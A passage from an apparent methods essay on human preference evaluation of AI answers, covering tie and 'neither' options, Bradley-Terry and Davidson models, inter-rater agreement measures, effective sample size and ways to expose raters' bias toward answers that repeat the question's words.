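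Liu and colleagues provide some evidence that people can look past wording. They split the reference summaries into single facts, and crowdworkers checked which of these facts each system's summary contained. After an adjustment for length, the systems' scores on this check had a correlation of 0.762 with the ratings people gave when they compared each summary with the reference. So raters who were told to compare content seem to have done so reasonably well. However, a summary that contains the same facts as the reference will often use the same words, so the correlation can't show which of the two the raters were responding to.

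A preference task could separate the effect of the passage's wording from the effect of its content by rewording the passage. Half of the raters would see "The Forth Bridge was opened on 4 March 1890", and the other half would see "The Prince of Wales inaugurated the new railway crossing over the Forth on 4 March 1890". Both groups would choose between the same two answers. If more raters chose "The Forth Bridge was opened in 1882" with the first passage than with the second, they would be responding to the passage's wording as well as its content.

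## Should raters be able to choose both answers or neither?

Suppose the passage says that the Forth Bridge opened on 4 March 1890, and a rater in a forced-choice task must choose between "The Forth Bridge was opened in 1882" and "In 1887." Neither answer is faithful, so even if the rater has read the passage carefully, the researcher will record a preference for an unfaithful answer. If the rater picks the first because it is at least a full sentence, it will also look as if the words repeated from the question persuaded a rater who could see the correct date.

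Researchers can avoid this preference for unfaithful answers by letting raters accept both answers or reject both. A single "tie" button isn't enough, because raters may press it for at least four reasons and researchers can't tell which one applied.

### What a tie can mean

| Judgement | What the rater thinks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both good | Each answer is acceptable | "4 March 1890." and "It was opened on 4 March 1890." |
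| Both bad | Neither answer is acceptable | "In 1882." and "In 1887." |
| Equally good | The answers don't differ in quality, whether high or low | Either pair above |
| Cannot tell | One answer may be better, but the rater doesn't know which | The rater can't find the date in the passage |

If both answers are bad, the developer needs to improve both systems, but if raters often can't tell, the problem may be with the passage or the instructions.

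A rater can also find both answers acceptable and still prefer the one that names the bridge, or reject both and still think that 1887 is closer to the truth. "Both good" and "both bad" compare each answer with a standard, while "equally good" compares the answers with each other. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, write the difference as a formula. The rater sees answers of quality q_a and q_b and has a threshold r that an answer must reach to be acceptable:

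```
both bad      if  max(q_a, q_b) < r
A is better   if  q_a > q_b, and the rater has not rejected both
```

A rater can decide which answer is better by comparing the two, but deciding whether both are bad requires comparing the better one with the threshold for an acceptable answer. Two answers can therefore differ greatly in quality and both still fail.

Voters seem to treat "tie" and "both are bad" differently. Chatbot Arena gives them four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. Chen and colleagues studied 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ties didn't change. They conclude that voters became harder to please as AI models in general improved. If one button had covered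 both verdicts, the models in each pair would have seemed to be becoming more alike.

The same result is a reason for caution about "neither" options, because a rejection in 2024 didn't mean quite the same thing as one in 2023. A standard based on a passage may be steadier than a general sense of what is good enough, since the passage gives 1890 no matter when a rater reads it. Chen and colleagues had no such passages, so their votes can't confirm this.

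### The options in the 2023 study

Chiesurin and colleagues let raters in their preference task choose one answer or tick "All completions are high quality" or "All completions are low quality". These options distinguish two good answers from two bad ones, but raters had no option for two equally mediocre answers or for being unable to tell. Someone who couldn't find the date in the passage had to guess or tick a box that didn't apply.

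The instructions also told raters to "find a reason to select one answer over the other" and to tick one of the two boxes only if they couldn't. A rater who took this literally and saw two wrong dates would still choose the one in a full sentence, because of the full sentence. So a vote for an answer in this study shows only that the rater found it better than the other one, not that they found it good.

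The trust experiment had only one such option, "I can't decide". Raters who chose it probably had no preference or were unsure, because the researchers had told them that every answer was correct. The published results label this option "None", which could be misread as a rejection of both answers.

### Recovering the hidden counts

The published results for the preference task give the total for each source and for "neither", but they count a "both" vote towards each of the two sources. One can work out the missing number by assuming 1,250 judgements per comparison:

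```
both = baseline total + other total + neither − 1,250
```

For DPR+GPT-3, the number of votes for both is 417 + 883 + 153 − 1,250 = 203. Subtracting 203 from each source's total leaves the votes for that source alone. The counts below are calculated this way, except those for "neither", which Chiesurin and colleagues published.

| Baseline compared with | Baseline only | Other source only | Both | Neither |
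|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR+GPT-3 | 214 (17%) | 680 (54%) | 203 (16%) | 153 (12%) |
| Closed-book GPT-3 | 518 (41%) | 538 (43%) | 21 (2%) | 173 (14%) |
| Human answers | 210 (17%) | 563 (45%) | 368 (29%) | 109 (9%) |

Only 21 "both" votes for the closed-book pairs is strangely low, even though closed-book GPT-3 gave fewer faithful answers. If the expert judgements apply to these pairs and the two sources made their errors independently, both answers were faithful in about 23% of the DPR+GPT-3 pairs, 13% of the closed-book pairs and 54% of the human pairs. For the DPR+GPT-3 and human pairs, raters chose "both" at somewhat more than half those rates. If they had done the same for the closed-book pairs, they would have chosen it in 7% to 9% of judgements, or about 90 to 110 times.

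Missing judgements are an unlikely explanation, because the published percentages fit a total of 1,250. The table could contain a mistake, the researchers may have recorded "both" votes differently in this comparison, or raters may have found the differences between these answers unusually clear. Chiesurin and colleagues don't comment on the 21, so anything that depends on it is uncertain.

### How often was "neither" the right choice?

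Experts judged 42.2% of the baseline's answers and 60.4% of DPR+GPT-3's to be unfaithful. If the two systems made these errors independently, both answers were unfaithful in roughly 25% of pairs. In those pairs, even a perfectly careful rater who was forced to choose would have picked an unfaithful answer.

Independence is only a guess, but the same error rates limit how far off it can be. For example, the experts found 78% of closed-book GPT-3's answers and 42.2% of the baseline's unfaithful. These rates add up to 120.2%, so both answers must be unfaithful in at least 20.2% of pairs.

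| Baseline compared with | Both unfaithful, if errors were independent | Lowest and highest possible | Raters chose "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR+GPT-3 | 25% | 3–42% | 12% |
| Closed-book GPT-3 | 33% | 20–42% | 14% |
| Human answers | 3% | 0–7% | 9% |

Raters probably chose "neither" too rarely in the first two comparisons. For closed-book GPT-3, they chose it 14% of the time, which is below the lowest possible true figure. The range for DPR+GPT-3 is too wide to be conclusive, but because DPR+GPT-3 shares a retriever with the baseline, the true figure is more likely to be above 25% than below it.

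In the third comparison, raters chose "neither" more often than faithfulness alone would justify. They must have rejected some pairs for another reason, such as both answers being too short. This makes the first two results look worse, since some of their "neither" votes presumably had nothing to do with faithfulness either.

We can roughly estimate how much faithfulness mattered by assuming that raters rejected pairs at one rate when at least one answer was faithful and at another when neither was. Rates of about 8% and 25%, respectively, fit all three comparisons well. This suggests that raters sometimes noticed or cared when neither answer was faithful, but still accepted at least one of them about three-quarters of the time. We can't conclude much more from three data points, and the human answers differed from GPT-3's in many other ways.

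This argument assumes that the 250 pairs resembled the 500 instances the experts judged. If raters ignored faithfulness altogether, 85% of the baseline's sampled answers would have to be faithful. Both answers would then be unfaithful in only about 9% of DPR+GPT-3 pairs and 12% of closed-book pairs, and raters would have used "neither" about as often as they should. Raters could also reasonably keep an unfaithful answer if it was true and useful, and the instructions pushed them to choose.

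Still, offering "neither" probably isn't enough. The option lets raters report a problem they have noticed, but it doesn't make them look for one. If a rater thinks "The Forth Bridge was opened in 1882" is right because it repeats the words of the question, they have no reason to reject it.

### What statistical models do with ties

Researchers who compare many systems usually turn the votes into one score per system. The common choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system a positive strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, the chance that A wins is a / (a + b). The chances of A and B winning add up to 1, so the model does not allow ties.

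One solution is to drop the ties. Another is to count each tie as half a win for both sides, which is how *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024)describes the practice at Chatbot Arena. A third is to extend the model, as Roger Davidson did in 1970:

```
P(A wins) = a / (a + b + ν√(ab))
P(B wins) = b / (a + b + ν√(ab))
P(tie)    = ν√(ab) / (a + b + ν√(ab))
```

The number ν (nu) controls how common ties are, and setting it to 0 gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. For a given ν, a tie is most likely when the two systems are equally strong. This is also true in an older extension by Rao and Kupper, where the judge can't distinguish two systems whose scores differ by less than some threshold.

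Suppose 100 raters compare A with B. Forty prefer A, 20 prefer B and 40 choose a tie.

| Treatment of the 40 ties | Calculation | A's strength relative to B |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 40 / 20 | 2.0 |
| Count half a win for each side | (40 + 20) / (20 + 20) | 1.5 |
| Davidson's model | ν = 1.41 gives chances of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 | 2.0 |

Half-wins make the systems look closer. With only two systems, Davidson's model gives the same relative strength as dropping the ties, but it also predicts how often raters will tie. (With more systems the two can differ, because a single ν has to fit every pair.)

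Suppose the 40 ties were 35 votes for "both good" and five for "both bad", or the reverse. The table would be the same in either case, but raters would have rejected both answers 5% of the time in the first and 35% in the second. No analysis can recover this difference after merging the two verdicts. Even when recorded separately, "both bad" doesn't fit a model of relative strength, because it depends on whether the answers meet a minimum standard.

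Counting a draw as half a win can even raise a model's rating for a bad answer. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happens in Elo, a rating system from chess. A model rated 100 points above its opponent has an expected score of 0.64. If a rater judges both answers bad and the system records a draw, each model scores 0.5, so the higher-rated model loses points and the lower-rated one gains them. The change is about 4.5 points if each result can move a rating by at most 32, a typical setting in chess.

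The recovered counts from the 2023 study show that this choice can change which source looks best.

| Source compared with the baseline | Chosen, alone or with the baseline | Share of votes after dropping ties | Share with half-wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR+GPT-3 | 70.6% | 76.1% | 68.6% |
| Human answers | 74.5% | 72.8% | 64.1% |

When compared with the baseline, the dataset's own human-written answers were chosen more often than DPR+GPT-3's. But in 29% of the comparisons involving human answers, raters thought the baseline's answer was good too. Dropping ties discards those votes, while counting them as half-wins gives the baseline as much credit as the human answer. Either method ranks DPR+GPT-3 above the human answers, although experts found its answers faithful less than half as often. The gap after dropping ties is small enough to be chance, but a leaderboard would still rank DPR+GPT-3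 higher.

The same problem arises in training. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, discuss Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model to favour the preferred answer in each pair and cannot represent a tie. In one widely used training set, GPT-4 had given both answers the same score in 12.1% of pairs. In the paper's example, both answers say that Ninette de Valois worked in ballet and both score 8.5, but the dataset labels one as preferred.

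Their alternative treats such a pair as a tie and trains the model to value both answers equally. If the model already does, the pair changes nothing. When both answers give a wrong date, this is an improvement because the model no longer learns to favour "The Forth Bridge was opened in 1882" for its style, but it doesn't learn to avoid either date.

Dropping ties can be reasonable if the only question is which system is better. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, drops them to calculate how many votes researchers need to detect a difference. Lee also discards both "Tie" and "Both Bad" votes from a programming dataset in which raters could run the code, so the analysis can't distinguish two programs that both crash from two that both work. The discarded votes are the most important ones for a study of faithfulness.

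### How often do raters choose a tie?

Ties are common enough for these decisions to matter. Guo and colleagues found that 29.4% of votes in an early Chatbot Arena dataset were ties, and Tang and colleagues found roughly 30–40% in three later Arena datasets. Neither figure separates "both are bad" votes from other ties. Tang and colleagues describe only three outcomes, so they probably counted "both are bad" votes as ties. Chen and colleagues found that 17% of votes were "both are bad". If that is typical, such votes may account for around half of the ties in Tang and colleagues' datasets.

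Researchers disagree about what leads to a tie. Lee looked at pairs of models on Arena with at least 200 decisive votes. The median tie rate was 11.4% across all these pairs, but 21.1% across close pairs, where the better model won no more than 60% of decisive votes. Davidson's statistical model predicts that close pairs will tie more often.

Tang and colleagues found that ties had almost no connection to how close two models' ratings were and depended more on the question. They had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 questions for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest questions than on others, and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. They also found that ignoring ties when updating ratings made predictions of later votes about 1–3% more accurate in relative terms.

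The two findings may be compatible. Lee measured closeness by the votes on each pair, whereas Tang and colleagues used each model's overall rating. Two models with similar ratings can still have different strengths, and voters would then often prefer one of them on a given question.

For questions with a source passage, the result about objective questions is probably more relevant. When a question has only one right answer, such as a date, two systems will often both find it, but they can also both miss it, especially if they share a retriever. A researcher should therefore expect many ties, both right and wrong, and can't treat them as a sign that the systems are equally good.

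### Do tie options encourage raters to avoid effort?

The main argument against these options is that they let raters avoid comparing the two answers with the passage. A rater who doesn't want to do that work can tick "both low quality" and move on, which survey researchers would call satisficing. The worry is strongest for "cannot tell", because a rater can choose it without claiming to have judged anything.

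Some evidence suggests that raters who often choose ties are less reliable. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), Zhao, Lin and colleagues had 15 experts compare Chinese paintings on qualities such as composition and brush technique. Five experts judged each pair and could choose either painting or a tie. Individual experts chose ties between 0% and 25.7% of the time, and those who chose them more often agreed less with the consensus. The researchers suggest that too many ties hide real differences in quality.

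But this doesn't show that the experts were avoiding effort. They had to look at each pair for at least 10 seconds before answering, and their median times were 21 to 28 seconds. The link may also come partly from the method, because the researchers built each expert's ranking from that expert's votes, and frequent tie votes provide less information about the order. Agreement with a consensus is also a doubtful test of faithfulness, because if four raters are fooled by "1882" and a fifth rejects both answers, the fifth is counted as disagreeing.

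Another argument for forcing a choice is that people or models can often tell which answer is better even when they would call the two equal. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested this with GPT-5 as the judge. When GPT-5 scored answers one at a time, many pairs received identical scores. In 3,662 of these pairs, one answer was better by the study's reference standard. When asked to compare the answers in these pairs directly, GPT-5 picked a winner 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases.

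This supports direct comparison but not forced choice, because GPT-5 could have answered "tie" and rarely did. Human raters might also behave differently. And correctly picking the better of two answers doesn't help if both are unfaithful.

Tie options reduce the number of votes that pick a winner. If 21.1% of votes are ties, a researcher who drops them needs about 27% more votes to get the same number that pick a winner. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) reports that Bradley-Terry rankings needed many more comparisons to stabilize when a large share were ties. In a simulation with artificial ties, however, the rankings stayed strongly correlated (0.8) even when up to half of the outcomes were ties.

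Removing the "both" and "neither" options wouldn't make careless raters more careful. Someone who wants to finish quickly can click on the first answer just as fast, and that click looks like a real preference. The researcher can at least see an excess of ties and look into it.

The 2023 counts also don't look like the work of raters who ticked a box to save time. Raters chose "both" or "neither" in 28% of judgements about DPR+GPT-3, 16% about closed-book GPT-3 and 38% about the human answers. The pay and the instructions were the same each time, so a simple wish to save effort should have produced similar rates. Instead, "both" was most common when both answers were most likely to be faithful. (The 16% depends on the unexplained 21, but the other two figures also differ by ten points.)

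Researchers can also make choosing a tie as much work as choosing an answer. In the trust experiment, Chiesurin and colleagues invited raters to write an explanation only if they couldn't decide, so a tie took slightly more work. Asking everyone for a reason would remove that difference. A more thorough solution is to ask raters whether the passage supports each answer, and then which answer they prefer. A rater could then reject both 1882 and 1887 and still say they preferred the full sentence, and nobody could skip the passage by just clicking "tie".

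## What does agreement between raters show?

Researchers often have several people judge the same pair of answers and report how often they agreed. High agreement shows that the raters were consistent, but not that their judgements were right. If they all favour answers that repeat the question, they will agree even when those answers are wrong.

### How to measure agreement

Suppose five raters compare ten pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer repeats the question's words and the other is short. Raters 1, 2 and 3 always choose the repetitive answer. Rater 4 chooses it in every pair except pair 9, and rater 5 in every pair except pair 10.

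| Pairs | Side of the screen with the repetitive answer | Votes for the repetitive answer | Votes for the short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Left | 5 | 0 |
| 5–8 | Right | 5 | 0 |
| 9 | Left | 4 | 1 |
| 10 | Right | 4 | 1 |

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of pairs with a majority. Here it is necessarily 100%, because five votes between two options always produce a majority.

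Raw agreement is the chance that two randomly chosen raters gave the same judgement on a pair. In a pair with a 4–1 split, 6 of the 10 ways to choose two raters give matching votes, so agreement is 0.6. With eight unanimous pairs and two 4–1 splits, the average over all ten pairs is (8 × 1 + 2 × 0.6) / 10, or 0.92.

Raters who guess will also agree some of the time. Most other measures therefore compare observed agreement, P_o, with the agreement expected by chance, P_e:

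```
corrected agreement = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Cohen's kappa:   P_e = Σ p₁p₂
Fleiss' kappa:   P_e = Σ p²
Gwet's AC1:      P_e = Σ p(1 − p) / (K − 1)

Krippendorff's alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e
```

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Cohen's kappa is for two raters, and p₁ and p₂ are how often each of them uses a given option. The other measures allow more raters and pool their votes, so p is an option's share of all votes. K is the number of options. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of how doctors read medical scans, gives the AC1 formula for several raters.

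Krippendorff's alpha compares observed disagreement with expected disagreement. *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016) explains that alpha differs from Fleiss' kappa mainly because it accounts for the number of votes, which matters little in a large sample. Alpha is also more accurate when votes are missing. In the paper's simulations, it stayed accurate with half the votes missing, while Fleiss' kappa was off by more than 20%.

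### One set of votes, two very different scores

In the ten pairs, the repetitive answer received 48 of the 50 votes, or 96%. Under Fleiss' kappa, the agreement expected by chance is 0.96² + 0.04², or 0.923. The observed agreement of 0.92 is slightly lower, so kappa is just below zero. Under AC1, the agreement expected by chance is only 0.077, so its score is 0.91.

A researcher could also record each vote as the side of the screen the rater chose. Each side would then have 25 votes, and the scores would change even though no rater voted differently.

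| Measure | Votes recorded as "repetitive" or "short" | Votes recorded as "left" or "right" |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a majority | 100% | 100% |
| Raw agreement | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Cohen's kappa, raters 4 and 5 | −0.11 | 0.62 |
| Fleiss' kappa | −0.04 | 0.84 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.02 | 0.84 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

The measures differ in the first column because raters mostly chose one option. Statisticians call this common problem the kappa paradox. In *BAIT* (2026), two people checked 50 news articles for signs of various biases. For one rare bias, they agreed on 45 articles (90%), but chance agreement was 87%, so kappa was 0.23. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports 84.7% raw agreement on whether 568 comments by human peer reviewers were correct, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.12 and an AC1 of 0.81.

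In the example, AC1 is high because the raters nearly always gave the same judgement, and kappa is near zero because they didn't pick out the same pairs as exceptions. A kappa near zero doesn't mean that the raters were guessing. In *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) suggest reporting at least two measures and warn against applying the usual labels for kappa, such as "moderate" or "substantial", to AC1. For a preference task, it would also help to report how many votes each option received and how the researcher coded them.

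Alpha and Cohen's kappa can differ even when there are two raters and no missing votes. For raters 4 and 5 in the first column, alpha is −0.06 and Cohen's kappa is −0.11. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, isn't quite right in stating that the two are equal under those conditions.

### Agreement in the 2023 study

Chiesurin and colleagues report only how often a majority of raters agreed. In the preference task, which had five votes per pair, a majority agreed 86.4% of the time for DPR+GPT-3, 77.6% for closed-book GPT-3 and 90% for the human answers.

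These figures are less impressive than they sound, because five people choosing at random would often produce a majority too. At least three of the five would choose the same option 63% of the time with three equally likely options, and 41% of the time with four. The paper doesn't explain whether the researchers counted "both" as a fourth option or as a vote for each answer.

The options weren't equally popular either, which raises the chance of a majority. The table shows how often five raters would reach a majority, assumed to mean at least three votes, if they chose at random but picked each option at the same rate as the real raters. Those rates come from counts recovered from the published totals.

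| Baseline compared with | Majority reported | By chance, if "both" is a separate option | By chance, if "both" counts for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR+GPT-3 | 86.4% | 67% | 92% |
| Closed-book GPT-3 | 77.6% | 74% | 78% |
| Human answers | 90% | 61% | 96% |

For DPR+GPT-3 and the human answers, agreement is well above chance when counted one way and below chance when counted the other, so we can't tell from the published figures how consistent the raters were. For closed-book GPT-3, agreement is close to chance either way. Raters may have agreed little about which of those answers they preferred, although this calculation relies on the suspiciously low count of 21 "both" votes.

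In the trust experiment, 20 people judged each of 15 pairs per feature. If a majority means at least 11 votes, people choosing at random among three equally likely options would produce one only 11% of the time. The right-hand column is instead calculated by assuming that, for every pair, the probability of each vote matched its share of the feature's overall votes.

| Feature | Pairs with a majority | Expected if all pairs were alike |
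|---|---|---|
| Lexical alignment | 80% | 72% |
| Pronouns | 53% | 40% |
| Fragments | 86% | 90% |

The overall preference was weaker for pronouns and more people were undecided, so we would expect fewer pairs to have a majority. The low figure therefore doesn't show that raters found those pairs especially confusing. The percentages are also imprecise, since 80% is 12 of 15 pairs (95% confidence interval about 52% to 96%) and 53% is 8 of 15 (about 27% to 79%).

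### Raters can agree and still be wrong

Suppose that in all ten pairs from the earlier example, the short answer gives the right date and the repetitive answer gives a wrong one. The majority is then wrong on every pair, and only two of the 50 votes are right. Raw agreement is still 0.92 and AC1 still 0.91. If the researcher records votes by side of the screen, Fleiss' kappa is 0.84, which would count as almost perfect on most scales.

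A better formula would not reveal the problem. All of these measures use only the votes, so they would give the same results if the repetitive answers were correct.

Agreement can rise as raters become more biased. If two raters each independently pick the wrong answer half the time, they agree on 50% of answer pairs. If each picks it 70% of the time, they agree on 58%. At 90%, they agree on 82%, the same as if each picked the right answer 90% of the time.

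Recruiting more raters with the same bias does not help either. If each rater independently has a 60% chance of picking the wrong answer, a majority of five is wrong 68% of the time and a majority of 25 is wrong 85% of the time.

To expose a shared bias, researchers need some pairs whose right answer they already know. They could show raters a passage that gives the date as 4 March 1890, offer the answers "The Forth Bridge was opened in 1882" and "4 March 1890", and count how often raters choose correctly. In the ten pairs above, accuracy would be 4%. The test pairs have to include the kind of error the researchers are studying, because a rater who relies on repeated words could easily pass an attention check in which one answer is nonsense.

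*Play Favorites* (2025), a study of bias in AI judges, reports accuracy and agreement separately. Its human raters took attention checks and judged 210 examples that a more experienced team had already labelled. They matched those labels 91% of the time on average, and all three raters agreed on 81% of the full dataset. But even experienced raters can share a bias. For faithfulness, writing the errors into the answers is safer, because the right choice then doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

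Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the raters within each of two groups can agree while the groups contradict each other. Jha used a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two experts had compared the same answers from language models. In 2,885 comparisons, the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts, but the two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of them. If one answer was better in those cases, two raters who agreed were wrong, and their agreement doesn't show which two. Some of these conflicts could be due to chance, since each group had only two people.

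Jha also had three AI models judge a sample of the comparisons. All three agreed with the crowdworkers' majority more often than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. So an AI judge's agreement with crowdworkers isn't necessarily independent evidence that the crowdworkers are right.

Task conditions can also make raters agree for the wrong reasons. James notes that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements, which may raise agreement if raters all take the same shortcut.

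The same problem could affect the experts in the 2023 study. Their pilot rounds probably made their standards more consistent, but two people can also come to share a mistake. Chiesurin and colleagues give no agreement figure for the experts' final judgements.

### What disagreement can reveal

Low agreement is still a useful warning, because it often means that raters understood the instructions differently. For another of the biases in *BAIT*, one annotator marked 24 of the 50 articles and the other marked 11. They seem to have had different thresholds for what counted, which clearer instructions might fix.

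Asking raters to mark their evidence makes such cases easier to recognise. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) analysed posts on the border between hateful and offensive. People had labelled each post as hateful, offensive or neither, and highlighted the words that justified their choice. In 58.2% of the cases where two people chose different labels, more than half of the words highlighted by either person were highlighted by both. These pairs had apparently noticed the same thing but applied different thresholds for the labels.

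Raters could mark the sentence in the passage that they used. Suppose two raters mark the sentence with the date 4 March 1890, but one prefers the repetitive answer with the wrong date. That rater may think "better" means better written. If the rater marks an unrelated sentence, it is more likely that they read carelessly or misunderstood the passage.

Raters may also disagree because a pair is hard to judge. *ReFigBench* (2026) had people compare AI systems' attempts to rebuild scientific figures as editable slides. When more than one person judged the same pair, they agreed only 59.1% of the time. An automated judge matched people's choices 46.7% of the time when it scored the two attempts almost equally, but 87.0% when its scores were far apart. A researcher who sees this pattern should check the close pairs before blaming the raters.

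Some disagreement depends on who the raters are. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), teams looked for arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. Agreement (alpha) ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 with the same task and guidelines, mainly because of who was on each team.

A rater who often disagrees with the others may be clicking at random, but removing raters for this reason alone would be risky. In the ten-pair example, raters 4 and 5 agree least with the others and are the only two who ever chose a right answer. Raters' accuracy on pairs with known answers would be a fairer test.

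### Why 300 votes can be worth far fewer

A large number of votes can also make a result look more certain than it is. In the trust experiment, the 300 judgements for each feature came from only 15 pairs. If one pair contained an awkward sentence, it could have affected all 20 votes on that pair. The votes also came from only 38 people across all three features, or about 24 votes each, so someone who always likes full sentences would have voted for them repeatedly.

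The researchers' chi-squared test treated all these votes as independent. A common formula estimates how many independent votes a set of grouped votes is worth:

```
effective votes = total votes / (1 + (votes per pair − 1) × ρ)
```

Here ρ (rho) measures how similar the votes on the same pair are, beyond the overall preference. If ρ is 0, the 300 votes are equivalent to 300 independent votes. At 0.1 they are equivalent to about 103, at 0.2 to about 63, and at 1 to only 15. We can apply the same correction to the test statistics, which are calculated from the published percentages, leaving out undecided votes. A test statistic has to exceed 3.84 to be significant.

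| Feature | Statistic if votes are independent | If ρ = 0.1 | If ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical alignment | 22.5 | 7.8 | 4.7 |
| Full sentence or fragment | 52.2 | 18.0 | 10.9 |
| Pronouns | 12.2 | 4.2 | 2.5 |

On these assumptions, the preference for full sentences is secure, the preference for repeated words is less secure, and the result for pronouns could disappear. Nobody outside the research team knows the real value of ρ. The correction also does not account for the same people judging many pairs, and doing so would weaken the results further.

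Another approach is to count pairs instead of votes. Raters reached a majority on 12 of the alignment pairs, but the paper doesn't report which version won each one. On a sign test, a 10–2 split in favor of the version with more repeated words would be just significant (p = 0.04), but a 9–3 split would not (p = 0.15).

With the individual votes, a researcher could estimate the uncertainty using the bootstrap. For the trust experiment, the researcher would draw 15 pairs at random from the original 15, allowing repeats and keeping all 20 votes on each pair together, and then calculate the preference in the new sample. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results would give a 95% confidence interval.

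A bootstrap interval for agreement should resample whole pairs, keeping each pair's votes together. Zapf and colleagues tested a bootstrap that Krippendorff had proposed for alpha, which ignores the dependence between raters and differs from this approach in two other ways. Its 95% intervals typically contained the true value only about 60% of the time. Intervals that kept the votes together came close to 95%, but they did better with 200 items than with 50, so an interval based on 15 pairs would be rough.

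Resampling only the pairs treats the raters as fixed. To find out whether other people would give similar results, the researcher should resample the raters as well. If a pair is drawn twice and a rater three times, that rater's vote on that pair counts six times. Alpha varied widely between teams in the enthymeme study, which is a good reason to resample raters too.

The alternative is a mixed-effects model, which estimates the influence of several features at once and allows for differences between pairs and raters:

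```
log odds of choosing answer A =
    b₀ + b₁ × difference in lexical alignment
       + b₂ × difference in faithfulness
       + b₃ × difference in length
       + pair effect + rater effect
```

The b₁ term estimates how much repeated words matter when the answers are equally faithful and equally long. The pair effect covers anything else about a pair that influences its raters, and the rater effect covers a person's general tendencies, such as picking the answer on the left. Raters may also differ in how much they like repetition, so the model can let b₁ vary from person to person. Without this, it may understate the uncertainty in the average.

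Hou and colleagues used a model of this kind in their study of citations, with length as one of the controls. The model allowed for differences between question types and between the AI systems that wrote the answers. It had no term for individual raters, and it couldn't have had one for the larger of their two datasets because that dataset contained only majority preferences.

### Reporting how the votes were spread

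The same vote total can come from different patterns of agreement. If 70% of all votes go to one system, perhaps 70% of raters preferred it in every pair, which suggests that raters have different tastes. Or perhaps all raters preferred it in 70% of pairs and none did in the rest, which suggests that the answers themselves varied. Publishing the votes for each pair would show which pattern occurred.

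*DiRAFT* (2026), which compares ways of generating financial transcripts, keeps both raters' judgements on each of its 100 pairs. When the raters prefer different transcripts, the researchers record two opposing votes rather than a tie. They report the number of such pairs along with the totals.

A single number for how much raters disagreed doesn't show which answer most of them chose. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) points out that an item that 20% of people label positive has the same variance as one that 80% label positive. In a preference task, a 4–1 vote for the right date would show the same amount of disagreement as a 4–1 vote for the wrong one.

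*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses the disagreement to score AI systems. Its method estimates how often each rater confuses one level of quality with another, then calculates the probability that an answer belongs to each level. An answer with a 70% chance of being correct, a 20% chance of being partly correct and a 10% chance of being wrong could score 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.8. A majority vote would mark it as correct. In the paper's experiments, this method ranked systems more consistently than majority votes did when raters differed in reliability.

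This method doesn't remove a bias that all the raters share, because it uses the majority's judgement as its first estimate of the truth. With the ten pairs above, it would begin by treating the wrong dates as correct, and would score raters 4 and 5 as less reliable because they each chose the right date once. A researcher could instead estimate each rater's reliability from pairs with known answers.

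## How can a preference task be built to resist the effect?

A rater who picks "The Forth Bridge was opened in 1882" over "4 March 1890" may not have noticed that the date is wrong, or may have noticed and still preferred the full sentence. If researchers ask only which answer is better, they record the same vote in both cases. A more resistant task would make raters check the date, and would record what they found separately from which answer they preferred.

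### Asking about errors directly

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how well a single overall score reflects a text's mistakes. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by four language models. One group of crowdworkers rated each text from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they liked. A different group checked each text for ten kinds of error, including factual errors and inconsistency with the request. Inconsistency is the closest of these to unfaithfulness, because a request for a summary included the article.

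The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it most. Factual errors and inconsistency lowered it much less, so a text could contain either and still score well. The true effects of these two errors may be somewhat larger, because crowdworkers tend to miss them, and a regression on incomplete error marks usually underestimates their effects.

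A second experiment measured how many they miss. For another 1,500 texts, hidden instructions told the models to write cautiously or assertively, or in simple or complex language, and some texts had no such instruction. Crowdworkers again marked the errors, and the researchers checked 300 examples themselves for each kind of error. These are the percentages of texts that each group marked, leaving out refusals:

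| Style of the text | Inconsistent (crowdworkers) | Inconsistent (researchers) | Factual error (crowdworkers) | Factual error (researchers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8.5 | 14.6 | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| No instruction | 5.0 | 15.2 | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Assertive | 2.6 | 19.3 | 2.2 | 24.6 |

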